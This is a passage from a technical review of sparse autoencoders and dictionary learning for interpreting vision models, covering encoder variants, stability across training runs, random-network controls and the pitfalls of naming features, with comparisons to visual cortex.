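Other versions change how the encoder decides which atoms are active. BatchTopK allows Bk active atoms across a batch of B inputs, so an image of a crowded street can use more than an image of an empty sky. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this shared limit, so the code for one image doesn't depend on the others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom and passes any value above it unchanged. Gated autoencoders use one calculation to decide whether an atom is active and another to set its strength. According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU has given the best reconstruction at a given sparsity, but it needs the most tuning, and better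 reconstruction doesn't reliably make the features more useful. Most of this evidence comes from language models.

Hierarchical autoencoders, usually called Matryoshka SAEs, use a different loss. The atoms have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors from several nested groups, such as the first 1,000 atoms, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Training the first 1,000 atoms to reconstruct every input on their own pushes them towards broad features, and later atoms can add detail.

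### Size, sparsity and what to measure

Researchers usually give a dictionary's size as a multiple of the number of units. Gorton used twice as many atoms as units in the first layer of InceptionV1 and eight times as many in later ones, while Sharma used 8,192 atoms for 768 units. For TopK autoencoders on language models, k is commonly between 32 and 150.

The penalty constant λ is harder to compare across studies because its effect depends on the scale of the activations and on whether the penalty sums the coefficients or averages them. Gorton's values range from 0.0000001 to 0.000005. Sharma's is 0.01, but it multiplies an average, so the larger value doesn't show that Sharma sought sparser codes. The number of active atoms is a better basis for comparison because it means the same thing in every study.

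*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that nobody has settled on good sizes or values of k for vision transformers. It tried many combinations and used autoencoders that left less than 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. To test how accurate the activations need to be, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, made the activations of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, progressively coarser and passed them to linear readouts for three tasks. Classifying images and outlining objects hardly suffered until the activations retained only about 80 per cent of their variance, but estimating depth needed about 90 per cent. A dictionary that is good enough for recognising objects may therefore have lost information about distance.

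After training, researchers should check the variance explained, the average number of active atoms and the share of dead atoms together. Sharma's autoencoder explained 99.78 per cent of the variance on new images, but that figure alone is weak evidence of sparsity, because any 768 linearly independent atoms can rebuild a 768-dimensional vector perfectly if the coefficients may have either sign.

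Dead atoms never or almost never activate. Barez and colleagues say that dead atoms can make up 10 to 50 per cent of a poorly tuned dictionary, and give an activation rate below 0.01 per cent as a possible definition. However, an atom for a rare animal might activate that seldom and still be useful. Common remedies are to restart dead atoms from inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, or to begin with a weak sparsity penalty and strengthen it gradually.

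Variance explained can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few enormous activations put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. An autoencoder can score very highly by getting that direction right. If w is the direction's share of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

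unexplained share of everything else ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For one model the reported score was 99.96 per cent, yet the autoencoder missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove that direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. Their main results don't cover vision models, but background patches with long activation vectors in transformers are a similar phenomenon, so it is worth calculating the score without the first principal component for vision models too.

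### What a one-step encoder loses

An SAE computes all its coefficients at once, while the algorithms that modelled V1 let the atoms compete over many steps. A small example shows the drawback of the SAE's approach. Suppose the activation is (2, 1), the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder can only take the dot product of the activation with each atom. The results are 2, 1 and 2.2.

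| Method | Coefficients, in the order above | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest dot product | 0, 0, 2.2 | (1.76, 1.32) | 0.16 |
| Keep the two largest | 2, 0, 2.2 | (3.76, 1.32) | 3.20 |
| Same two atoms, best coefficients | 0.67, 0, 1.67 | (2, 1) | 0 |

The activation's squared length is 5, so one atom explains 96.8 per cent of it. Adding a second atom makes the reconstruction much worse. The two atoms the encoder selected can rebuild the activation exactly, but their coefficients are wrong. The atoms overlap, with a dot product of 0.8, and the encoder counts their shared component twice.

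The locally competitive algorithm solves this by having each active unit subtract its output, multiplied by the overlap, from the other units' inputs. With a threshold close to zero, the first unit settles at 0.67 (2 − 0.8 × 1.67) and the third at 1.67 (2.2 − 0.8 × 0.67), which are the exact coefficients. The second unit receives 1 − 0.6 × 1.67, which is zero, so it stays silent.

Real SAEs do better than this because they learn encoder weights that can differ from the atoms. For (2, 1), the weights (1, −1.33) for the first atom and (0, 1.67) for the third would give the exact code. For (1, 2), however, the sparse solution combines the second and third atoms with coefficients of 1.25 each, and the third atom would need the weights (1.25, 0). The third atom's correct coefficient is 1.67 times the second coordinate when it is combined with the first atom, and 1.25 times the first coordinate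 when it is combined with the second. One dot product followed by a ReLU cannot compute both, so an encoder with only one step can produce wrong codes even when the dictionary is perfect.

The encoder's advantage is speed, which matters when there are billions of vectors. Barez and colleagues report that comparisons with classical dictionary learning support this trade-off, and that classical methods sometimes find better dictionaries. Researchers can separate encoder error from dictionary error by keeping the SAE's atoms and recomputing the codes with an iterative algorithm. If the reconstruction improves greatly at the same sparsity, much of the error came from the encoder.

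### Shrinkage, splitting and absorption

The ℓ1 penalty causes shrinkage, making coefficients too small. If an input is exactly 2 times one atom and λ is 0.4, the autoencoder minimises (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which gives a coefficient of 1.8. Every feature that appears alone loses 0.2, and one weaker than 0.2 disappears. Reconstructions are therefore consistently too short, and multiplying the codes by a number slightly above 1 reduces the error. TopK avoids this because it has no penalty on size, while gated and JumpReLU autoencoders reduce it by separating whether an atom is active from how strongly it is active.

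Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides one atom into several. A small dictionary might have one atom for dogs, and a larger one might have separate atoms for spaniels, terriers and sheepdogs. Researchers can detect splitting by training dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations and looking for atoms in the larger ones that point in nearly the same direction as a single atom in the smaller one. Splitting is often useful because the finer atoms may be easier to name. However, it makes the number of dog atoms depend more on the size of the dictionary than on how the model represents dogs.

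Absorption is more harmful because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise looks sensible. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "spots" along two directions at right angles, and a photograph of a Dalmatian activates each with strength 1. A Dalmatian atom halfway between them can reconstruct that activation by itself. The ℓ1 penalty favours this atom for the same reason that it favoured coding a horse beside a cat as a car. A TopK limit also favours it, because using one atom instead of two leaves room for another. The dog atom then responds to other dogs but not to Dalmatians.

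Barez and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where an atom for words starting with S can fail to activate on "short" because a separate atom for that word activates instead. They recommend training a linear readout to detect the concept. Absorption is likely if the readout responds strongly, the concept's own atom is inactive, and another active atom is partly aligned with the readout's direction. Absorption could make a good match between an atom and a neuron in the brain look poor, since a neuron that responds to all dogs would respond to Dalmatians when the dog atom doesn't. Matryoshka training should help if the dog atom is in the first group and the Dalmatian atom is not, because the first group must then use the dog atom to reconstruct Dalmatians.

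### Older methods for the same problem

SAEs are one way to split a matrix of activations into atoms and coefficients. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) puts the activations in a matrix A, with one row per vector, and approximates it by ZDᵀ, where Z holds the coefficients (codes) and D the atoms. K-means, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and SAEs all minimise the squared difference between A and ZDᵀ, under different constraints. ICA, which Ringach compared with V1, has the same form but a different objective. The table shows each method applied to the two neurons from the first worked example, which responded to a horse with (1, 0), a cat with (0, 1) and a car with (0.71, 0.71).

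| Method | Constraint | Horses, cats and cars in two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each code has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Can have an atom for each, but a horse beside a car needs another atom |
| PCA | Atoms are at right angles | Allows at most two atoms |
| ICA | Coefficients are as independent as possible | Allows at most two atoms in its classical form |
| NMF | Atoms and coefficients are never negative | Horse and cat atoms rebuild everything, so nothing favours a car atom |
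| SAE | An encoder computes the code, with few nonzero coefficients | Can have all three atoms and combine them |

NMF also requires non-negative activations, which layers ending in a ReLU produce but most transformer layers do not. A common alternative, semi-NMF, allows negative values in the atoms but keeps the coefficients non-negative.

Fel and colleagues compared two NMF variants with ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on four large vision models. The SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately at the same sparsity, but their results varied more between runs. It is less clear how ICA compares with SAEs. Early studies found no advantage for ICA, but Barez and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which it performed about as well as SAEs. Those researchers attributed the earlier results to implementations poorly suited to neural activations.

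### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014 that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It was one of the first networks that researchers tried to understand neuron by neuron. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a family of neurons in its early layers that detect curves, each over its own range of orientations. Some orientations had no neuron that preferred them, and many other neurons responded to unrelated things.

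Gorton trained ReLU autoencoders on five early layers, using 5 billion activation vectors in total, and tested the curve atoms on artificial images of curves at many orientations and radii, as in the original study. Some atoms closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations those neurons did not cover. The network therefore represented those orientations in combinations of neurons.

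The autoencoders also split some neurons with mixed selectivity into separate atoms. One neuron with no clear interpretation split into atoms for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor-like patterns. Another, which responded to curves at two very different orientations, split into one atom for each curve and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third atom was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the third atom's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve atoms rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the penalty partly determines how a neuron divides.

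Gorton called the study a very early report and gave examples instead of a systematic count. Some layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton first trained on a single branch, expecting each feature to stay within one. A later dictionary for a whole layer showed that many features spread across branches. Even the atom most concentrated on the branch with 5 × 5 filters had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, though curve detectors were among the more concentrated. The original curve atoms remain valid, but the single-branch dictionaries must have missed parts of other features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examines the branches again and reports examples of superposition across layers.

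*Structuring Sparsity* questions whether curves are best described by separate atoms. Orientation is continuous, so the activations for a curve that turns through 360 degrees should form a closed loop. An ordinary SAE has to cover the loop with many atoms, each for a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues instead grouped the atoms into blocks. Their autoencoders keep the k blocks with the largest norm and let the coefficients within each block vary freely. A single block then responded to curves at every orientation.

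Fel and colleagues gave this block 16 dimensions, but three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of its variance. The largest repeats every 360 degrees and distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it gives the same value for a curve and its upside-down version, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. They suggest that neurons which respond to opposite orientations read from the second pattern.

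If they are right, the number of curve atoms and their preferred angles come from the dictionary rather than the network, and there is little point in matching each atom to a cell in V1. But the method cannot show that the network has no preferred angles, because it selects a block by its length, which stays the same if the axes inside the block rotate. It therefore treats all axes within a block as equally good from the start. Anyone who thinks, as Khosla and colleagues do, that the tuning of individual neurons matters would need other evidence to settle the question.

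### What vision transformers have added

Fel and colleagues also applied their blocks to DINOv3. They compared dictionaries by the number of bits needed to describe an activation, counting the bits for which blocks are active, their coefficients, the reconstruction error, and a share of the dictionary's storage. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and beat single atoms at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. When they allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, the average block still used only about three. One block tracked scene brightness as an artificial sun moved around a series of 3D models, regardless of the object.

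*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of three transformers: one that learned from class labels, DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The researchers also rated a mixture of atoms and single neurons without knowing which was which, and 16 people from outside the field did a similar exercise. Both groups found the atoms easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with atoms for things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

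The researchers then labelled about 6,600 atoms by hand, 200 per layer. In the second layer of the label-trained transformer, they found curve detectors that together covered all angles, much like those in InceptionV1. An atom in a deeper layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals. The curve detectors show that similar features can appear in networks with very different architectures, which makes it more plausible that they could also appear in a brain.

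Other atoms reflect how transformers work. Some respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image, because the model receives each patch's position as part of its input. One atom in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner falls within a single patch. This atom describes the network accurately, but the cortex doesn't divide images into patches, so there is no reason to expect a neuron that behaves the same way.

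## Checking that the atoms belong to the network

An autoencoder will produce a dictionary from any large set of vectors, so finding an atom for animals' foreheads doesn't prove that the network uses it. A basic test is to train the autoencoder again from different random weights. If the second dictionary has no forehead atom, the first atom may have arisen by chance, and there is little point in looking for a matching neuron in visual cortex. We can expect two runs to agree only if the activations contain enough information to determine the atoms.

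### When the data determine the atoms

A dictionary is identifiable if only one set of atoms fits the data, apart from changes in order and scale. Reordering the atoms together with their coefficients, or doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficient, leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

Without sparsity there would be far more freedom. For any invertible matrix R,

Dz = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

so the atoms DR with the codes R⁻¹z rebuild the data exactly as well as the originals. But this mixing usually turns a code with a few nonzero entries into one with many, so requiring sparse codes rules out most of the alternatives.

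Suppose a layer has three units and four atoms, and every image uses exactly two of the atoms. Each activation vector then lies on one of six planes, one for each pair of atoms. Three planes meet along each atom, because it pairs with three others, while any other line where planes cross normally lies on only two. Given enough images, someone could find the planes and identify the atoms from the lines where three of them meet. If every image used three atoms, the vectors would fill the whole space and there would be no planes to find.

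Klindt and colleagues (2025) take a more general condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If M units store N features, of which at most K are active at once, the codes can be recovered with high probability when M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). If the constant were 1, storing 100,000 features would take about 380 units with 50 features active and about 1,240 units with 200 active. A layer of 768 units would be large enough only in the first case.

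Compressed sensing assumes that the atoms are already known. For the harder problem of learning them, Klindt and colleagues rely on *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) and conclude that sparse coding should recover the true variables up to order and scale. The guarantee applies to the best possible solution. Training can settle on a worse one, because the objective has many local minima and finding the best code is computationally hard.

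### Whether activations meet the conditions

These results require each activation vector to be a weighted sum of a few underlying causes. Klindt and colleagues argue that training a network to classify images produces such vectors. Let z be the hidden variables behind an image, g the process that turns them into pixels, and f the network. Both g and f are nonlinear, but Klindt and colleagues claim that the composition h(z) = f(g(z)) is linear.

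The proof comes from Reizinger and colleagues. A linear classifier gives each class a score, the dot product of its weights w with the activations. In a perfect classifier, the difference between two classes' scores equals the logarithm of the odds between them. Reizinger and colleagues assume that the hidden variables for each class cluster around a typical value v. If the classes are equally common and equally spread out, the log odds between classes a and b are linear in z, which gives

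(wₐ − w_b)·h(z) = κ(vₐ − v_b)·z

where κ measures how tight the clusters are. With enough varied classes, these equations can hold only if h is linear. The activations are then Φz for some matrix Φ, whose columns are the atoms that sparse coding should find.

Klindt and colleagues subtracted activations as well as adding them. They took the activations for a pink ball, subtracted those for a ball, and added those for an elephant. The result was close to the activations for a pink elephant, so "pink" had roughly the same direction for both objects.

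The argument has a gap, which the paper acknowledges. The theorem assumes as many units as hidden variables, so it leaves out superposition, the main reason for using sparse coding. It also places the hidden variables on a sphere, where most are nonzero, while sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. Some variables, such as an object's pose, are circular and don't fit on a single straight axis. A plain sum also doesn't record which properties belong together, so a blue triangle beside a red square would produce the same vector as a blue square beside a red triangle. The theory makes it plausible that a vision model has recoverable atoms, but it doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder trained on a real model will recover them.

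### Pairing the atoms of two dictionaries

The order of atoms is arbitrary, so atom 12 in one run need not correspond to atom 12 in another. To compare two dictionaries, researchers pair the atoms one to one and measure the cosine similarity of each pair, which is the dot product when both atoms have length 1. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. This average is 1 for identical dictionaries. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative, although the best match among thousands of random atoms would be higher.

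The one-to-one rule matters when a dictionary contains near-duplicates. Suppose one run finds the horse, cat and car atoms from the first worked example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and another finds (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). If we match each atom from the second run to its nearest atom in the first, two of them match the car and the average cosine is 0.99. Under a one-to-one pairing, (0.8, 0.6) has to match the horse, with a cosine of 0.8, and the average falls to 0.93 because the second run has no horse atom.

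### How far random seeds change the result

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues trained several methods four times each on DINOv2's activations for ImageNet, changing only the random seed. For dictionaries of 2,000 atoms, the table gives the average cosine similarity between atoms from different runs, after the best pairing, and the variance explained. Convex NMF is a variant of NMF whose atoms are weighted averages of data points.

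| Method | Agreement between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder with ℓ1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |

The pattern was similar when Fel and colleagues altered 5 or 10 per cent of the images. They interpret a score near 0.5 as meaning that roughly half the atoms return and the rest are new. The average alone can't establish this, because it would also be about 0.5 if every atom returned at 60 degrees to its original direction.

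The same problem occurs in language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that dictionaries of 131,000 atoms, trained on part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. They also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones, as in the table. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, cite work by Song and colleagues on language models that found the opposite. Different numbers of dead atoms may explain part of the conflict.

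Klindt and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be at fault, since its one-step encoder can't compute the best sparse codes. If so, the activations could have one correct dictionary that training fails to find. They cite evidence that encoders with more layers recover codes better, but this doesn't show that the atoms would then agree between runs.

Two runs can also learn different atoms that span the same subspace. If one run finds the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the best average cosine is 0.71, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar in language models. For each atom, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in an independent run. Stable atoms carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations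 and predict text. Unstable atoms contributed little and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but as a group they occupied subspaces that recurred between runs.

If vision models behave the same way, a researcher could discard the unstable atoms before a comparison with the brain without making reconstruction much worse. The recurring subspaces might still be worth comparing as wholes, as with the block that covered curves at every orientation in InceptionV1. Good reconstruction does not show that the same atoms would appear if the run were repeated. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

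### Tying the atoms to the data

An ordinary autoencoder can place an atom anywhere, including in directions where the network produces no activations. Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so each atom stays inside the convex hull of those vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

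With hundreds of millions of vectors, learning a weight for each would be impractical. Fel and colleagues therefore used k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres. The centres lie inside the data cloud and miss its extremes, so a relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance away from the averages. With one atom per row, the dictionary is

D = WC + Λ

where C contains the centres, W the weights and Λ the small corrections, whose size can't exceed a limit δ. Training adjusts W and Λ and leaves C fixed. On DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.927 for agreement between runs and explained 89.3 per cent of the variance. It therefore appeared to combine the stability of NMF with the accuracy of a TopK autoencoder.

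They also tested the atoms without comparing runs. The last layer of a classifier has one direction for each class, and one might expect a useful dictionary to contain atoms near those directions. For an ordinary vision transformer and dictionaries of 32,000 atoms, the average cosine between a class direction and its nearest atom was 0.29 with TopK and 0.50 with the relaxed version. The result depends on the settings. With only 512 atoms and the same δ, the relaxed version scored 0.12 on ConvNeXt, below TopK's 0.17.

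In another test, the researchers made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and set the number of atoms equal to the number of objects in the set. They measured how accurately the best atom for each object indicated whether that object was in the picture. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 81 per cent for TopK and 94 per cent for the relaxed archetypal version. The TopK score is less impressive than it looks because, if the objects appear equally often, an atom that never activates is right 80 per cent of the time for a set of 20 and 56 per cent for a set of nine. The archetypal atoms clearly separated the objects better, but the researchers already knew how many atoms to use.

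### The dispute over archetypal stability

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the archetypal atoms agree between runs because they start in the same place. In the public implementation, every run starts with each atom exactly on one of the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training, although the encoder's weights differ. The ordinary autoencoders in the comparison start each run with a different random dictionary. They therefore distinguish stability, meaning agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that started far apart move closer together, and only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the atoms.

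They tested this on DINOv2's activations for photographs of rabbits, the example in Fel and colleagues' public notebook, and on a layer of a small language model, Pythia-160m. In the table, distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity after the best pairing, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Training method | DINOv2: distance between runs | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: distance between runs | Pythia: variance explained |
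|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, same shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK autoencoder agreed better between runs than the archetypal one when both had the shared start. When Brzozowski and Chung removed the convex hull constraint from the archetypal version, they got exactly the same figures as for the ordinary one, as expected, because the two then do the same calculation. The constraint is therefore unnecessary for the agreement, and in these tests it also made the reconstructions worse.

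To test whether the constraint helps runs converge, archetypal autoencoders were trained from different random starts on the language model Pythia. The average distance from each atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK reached 0.17, so the constraint seems to have slowed convergence. The test wasn't run on vision models. For vision, the evidence shows that a shared start is enough to produce agreement, but not how archetypal runs with different starts would behave.

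The critique also covers the cosine score. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so atoms can look alike just because the data as a whole lie far from it. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their mean, (10, 0), is subtracted. For DINOv2, the average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.298 before centring the data and about zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardising the activations, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. This casts doubt on scores produced with that code, though the published experiments may have included the step.

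The rabbit experiment covers one kind of image with one group of settings, and longer training might change the results. It still supports Fel and colleagues' original warning, since the distance of 0.433 for ordinary TopK corresponds to a similarity of 0.567, close to their 0.542. The critique also doesn't affect the classifier and collage tests. But the 0.927 isn't evidence that independent runs find the same atoms. A shared starting point wouldn't help in a comparison with the brain either, because a model's atoms and a brain's atoms are directions in different spaces.

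### Dictionaries of different sizes

A method that finds the same atoms on every run might still find different ones with a larger dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined this in two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones).

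One test for completeness is to move atoms from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added atom carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now counted twice. On GPT-2, atoms whose cosine similarity with every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 atoms in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller dictionary had no close equivalent. The errors of small dictionaries therefore come partly from missing features, not just from representing features roughly.

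Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six atoms can describe a blue square with one colour atom and one shape atom. A dictionary of nine can have an atom for each combination, so it needs only one atom per image. The sparsity penalty favours these combined atoms, as it favoured the Dalmatian atom, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

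To see whether this happens in practice, they trained another autoencoder, with 2,304 atoms of its own, on the 49,152 atoms of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It described each original atom with about four simpler ones on average. An atom for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into atoms for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. When a language model was given descriptions of the simpler atoms and had to choose the original from five options, it was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Many of the simpler atoms closely resembled those in a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

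The simpler atoms explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the originals, so the Einstein atom may contain something that its parts don't. Leask and colleagues also didn't test vision models, but the incentive to merge colour and shape isn't specific to text. If an atom for blue squares matched a voxel in visual cortex, a smaller dictionary might describe the same match with separate atoms for blue and for squares, and the match alone wouldn't show which description was right. Comparing several dictionary sizes would at least show whether the conclusion depends on the size chosen.

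### One dictionary for several vision models

The comparisons so far have been between dictionaries for the same network. An atom that appears in several networks would be more likely to reflect the visual world, rather than one network's quirks. If each model had its own dictionary and the dictionaries were matched afterwards, mismatches could come from real differences between the models or from the instability of the dictionaries. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead trained one system on DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from images paired with text) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet.

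Each model has its own encoder and dictionary, but all three share a list of 6,144 coefficients. At every training step, the system picks one model at random and encodes its activations for a batch of images as a sparse code. It then uses that code to reconstruct all three models' activations for the same images, and adds up the errors. Coefficient 50 might therefore stand for dog faces in every model, although the corresponding atoms are directions in three different spaces.

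The codes from any one model could account for part of the variance in the other models' activations, though each model's codes reconstructed its own activations best. More than 1,000 coefficients were active about equally often in all three models. Among the 100 or so that contributed most to the reconstructions, 50 to 80 per cent of activations occurred at the same place in the same image in every model. The shared features ranged from colours and curves to bolts and the faces of animals in a group. Other features appeared almost only in DINOv2, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point and scenes viewed at an angle.

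Training favours shared features, because a coefficient that helps to reconstruct three models reduces the error more than one that helps with a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues report that the most important features tend to be the most universal, with a correlation of 0.63 between a coefficient's contribution to the reconstruction and how often it is active in all three models at once. Some of that correlation arises because a coefficient that is active more often has more chances to coincide across models and also has a higher average activation, which determines its contribution.

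Thasarathan and colleagues then compared the shared dictionaries with ones trained separately for each model. The proportion of atoms that had a cosine above 0.5 with a separately trained atom was 23 per cent for SigLIP, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 38 per cent for the classifier, compared with zero for random atoms. They suggest that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But two dictionaries trained separately for the same model also disagree, so the comparison needs a baseline for how many atoms match when only the seed changes. The strongest result here is that different models' activations can predict one another through a sparse code, which is closer to weak alignment than to a match between individual units.

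### Networks that have learned nothing

Stable atoms could still come from the images or the architecture rather than from what the network learned. To check, researchers can train a dictionary on a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the network. In another, they used the weights the models had before training.

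The atoms were scored automatically. A language model read passages that activated an atom and described what they had in common. A language model was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the description to judge whether the atom responded to those words. An atom got a high score if these judgements were accurate.

In many settings, the atoms of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and its atoms scored near chance. The scores can therefore be used to identify meaningless atoms, but not to show that training produced the meaningful ones.

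A random network can have interpretable atoms because its input is already structured. If an input x equals Dz for a sparse code z, then a layer that multiplies it by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The output has different atoms but exactly the same sparse code. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations the sparse structure remained after these steps and sometimes became clearer.

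The trained and random models did differ in what their atoms detected. In random models, an atom tended to respond to one word or fragment, whatever layer the atom came from. In trained models, atoms in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract features. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which automated scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks, and autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

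The same control makes sense for vision models, although Heap and colleagues tested only language models. Olshausen and Field's atoms show that photographs have a sparse structure of edges before any network processes them, so a random layer might preserve some of that structure. Edge atoms in an early layer would then be weaker evidence of learning than an atom for foreheads, which must respond to foreheads that differ greatly between animals. If a dictionary from an untrained vision model matched V1 as well as one from the trained model, the match would not be evidence that training gave the network the brain's features.

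## Checking what a feature means

Researchers can misname an atom even if it appears in every training run and is absent from untrained networks. The claim that a model and the cortex contain the same kinds of feature depends on someone's judgement of what each atom detects. If a "face" atom actually responds to bare skin, its agreement with a face-selective part of IT doesn't show that both detect faces. Researchers usually name an atom after looking at the pictures that activate it most. Stronger tests check whether the name can be used to predict the atom's response to new pictures, and whether changing the atom's coefficient alters the network's output in the way the name implies.

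### Why the top images mislead

In Sharma's dictionary for the aircraft classifier, the 50 patches that most strongly activate one atom show mainly rear landing gear, and all of them come from Boeing 737s. The names "landing gear" and "Boeing 737 landing gear" fit those patches equally well, but only the first implies that the atom would also respond to an Airbus's landing gear. The test set contained about 49,000 patches, so either name is based on the top 0.1 per cent.

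Precision and sensitivity measure how well a feature's name fits. Precision is the share of the images activating the feature that match its name, and sensitivity is the share of the images matching the name that activate the feature. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 photographs contain a dog, and that someone has named a feature "dog" because the 20 images that activate it most strongly all show dogs. Its precision is the share of all the photographs activating it, including those outside the top 20, that contain a dog. Its sensitivity is the share of the 500 dog photographs that activate it.

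| Photographs counted as active | Number | With a dog | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 20 | 20 | 100% | 4% |
| Above half the maximum activation | 100 | 98 | 98% | 20% |
| Any activation above zero | 400 | 300 | 75% | 60% |

The name "dog" looks perfect from the top images because they leave out 100 photographs that activate the feature but contain no dog, perhaps of wolves and fur rugs, and 200 photographs of dogs that don't activate it. Absorption could explain the missing dog photographs, for example if Dalmatians have their own atom. Looking at more of the top images would eventually reveal the photographs without dogs but never the missing dogs, because an image that doesn't activate the feature can't appear in the ranking.

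Precision also depends on how common dogs are in the collection of photographs. If only 50 of the 10,000 contained a dog, and the feature kept the same rates of hits and false alarms, it would be active on 30 dogs and about 105 other pictures. Its precision would fall to 22 per cent, while its sensitivity would stay at 60 per cent. A name that fits a feature well on ImageNet, which has many photographs of dogs, may therefore fit it badly on the COCO scenes shown to participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

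Another problem is that properties occur together. Gu and colleagues show two features that are active on nearly the same bird photographs and in nearly the same places, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. A feature's top images can therefore show where it is active without showing which property activates it.

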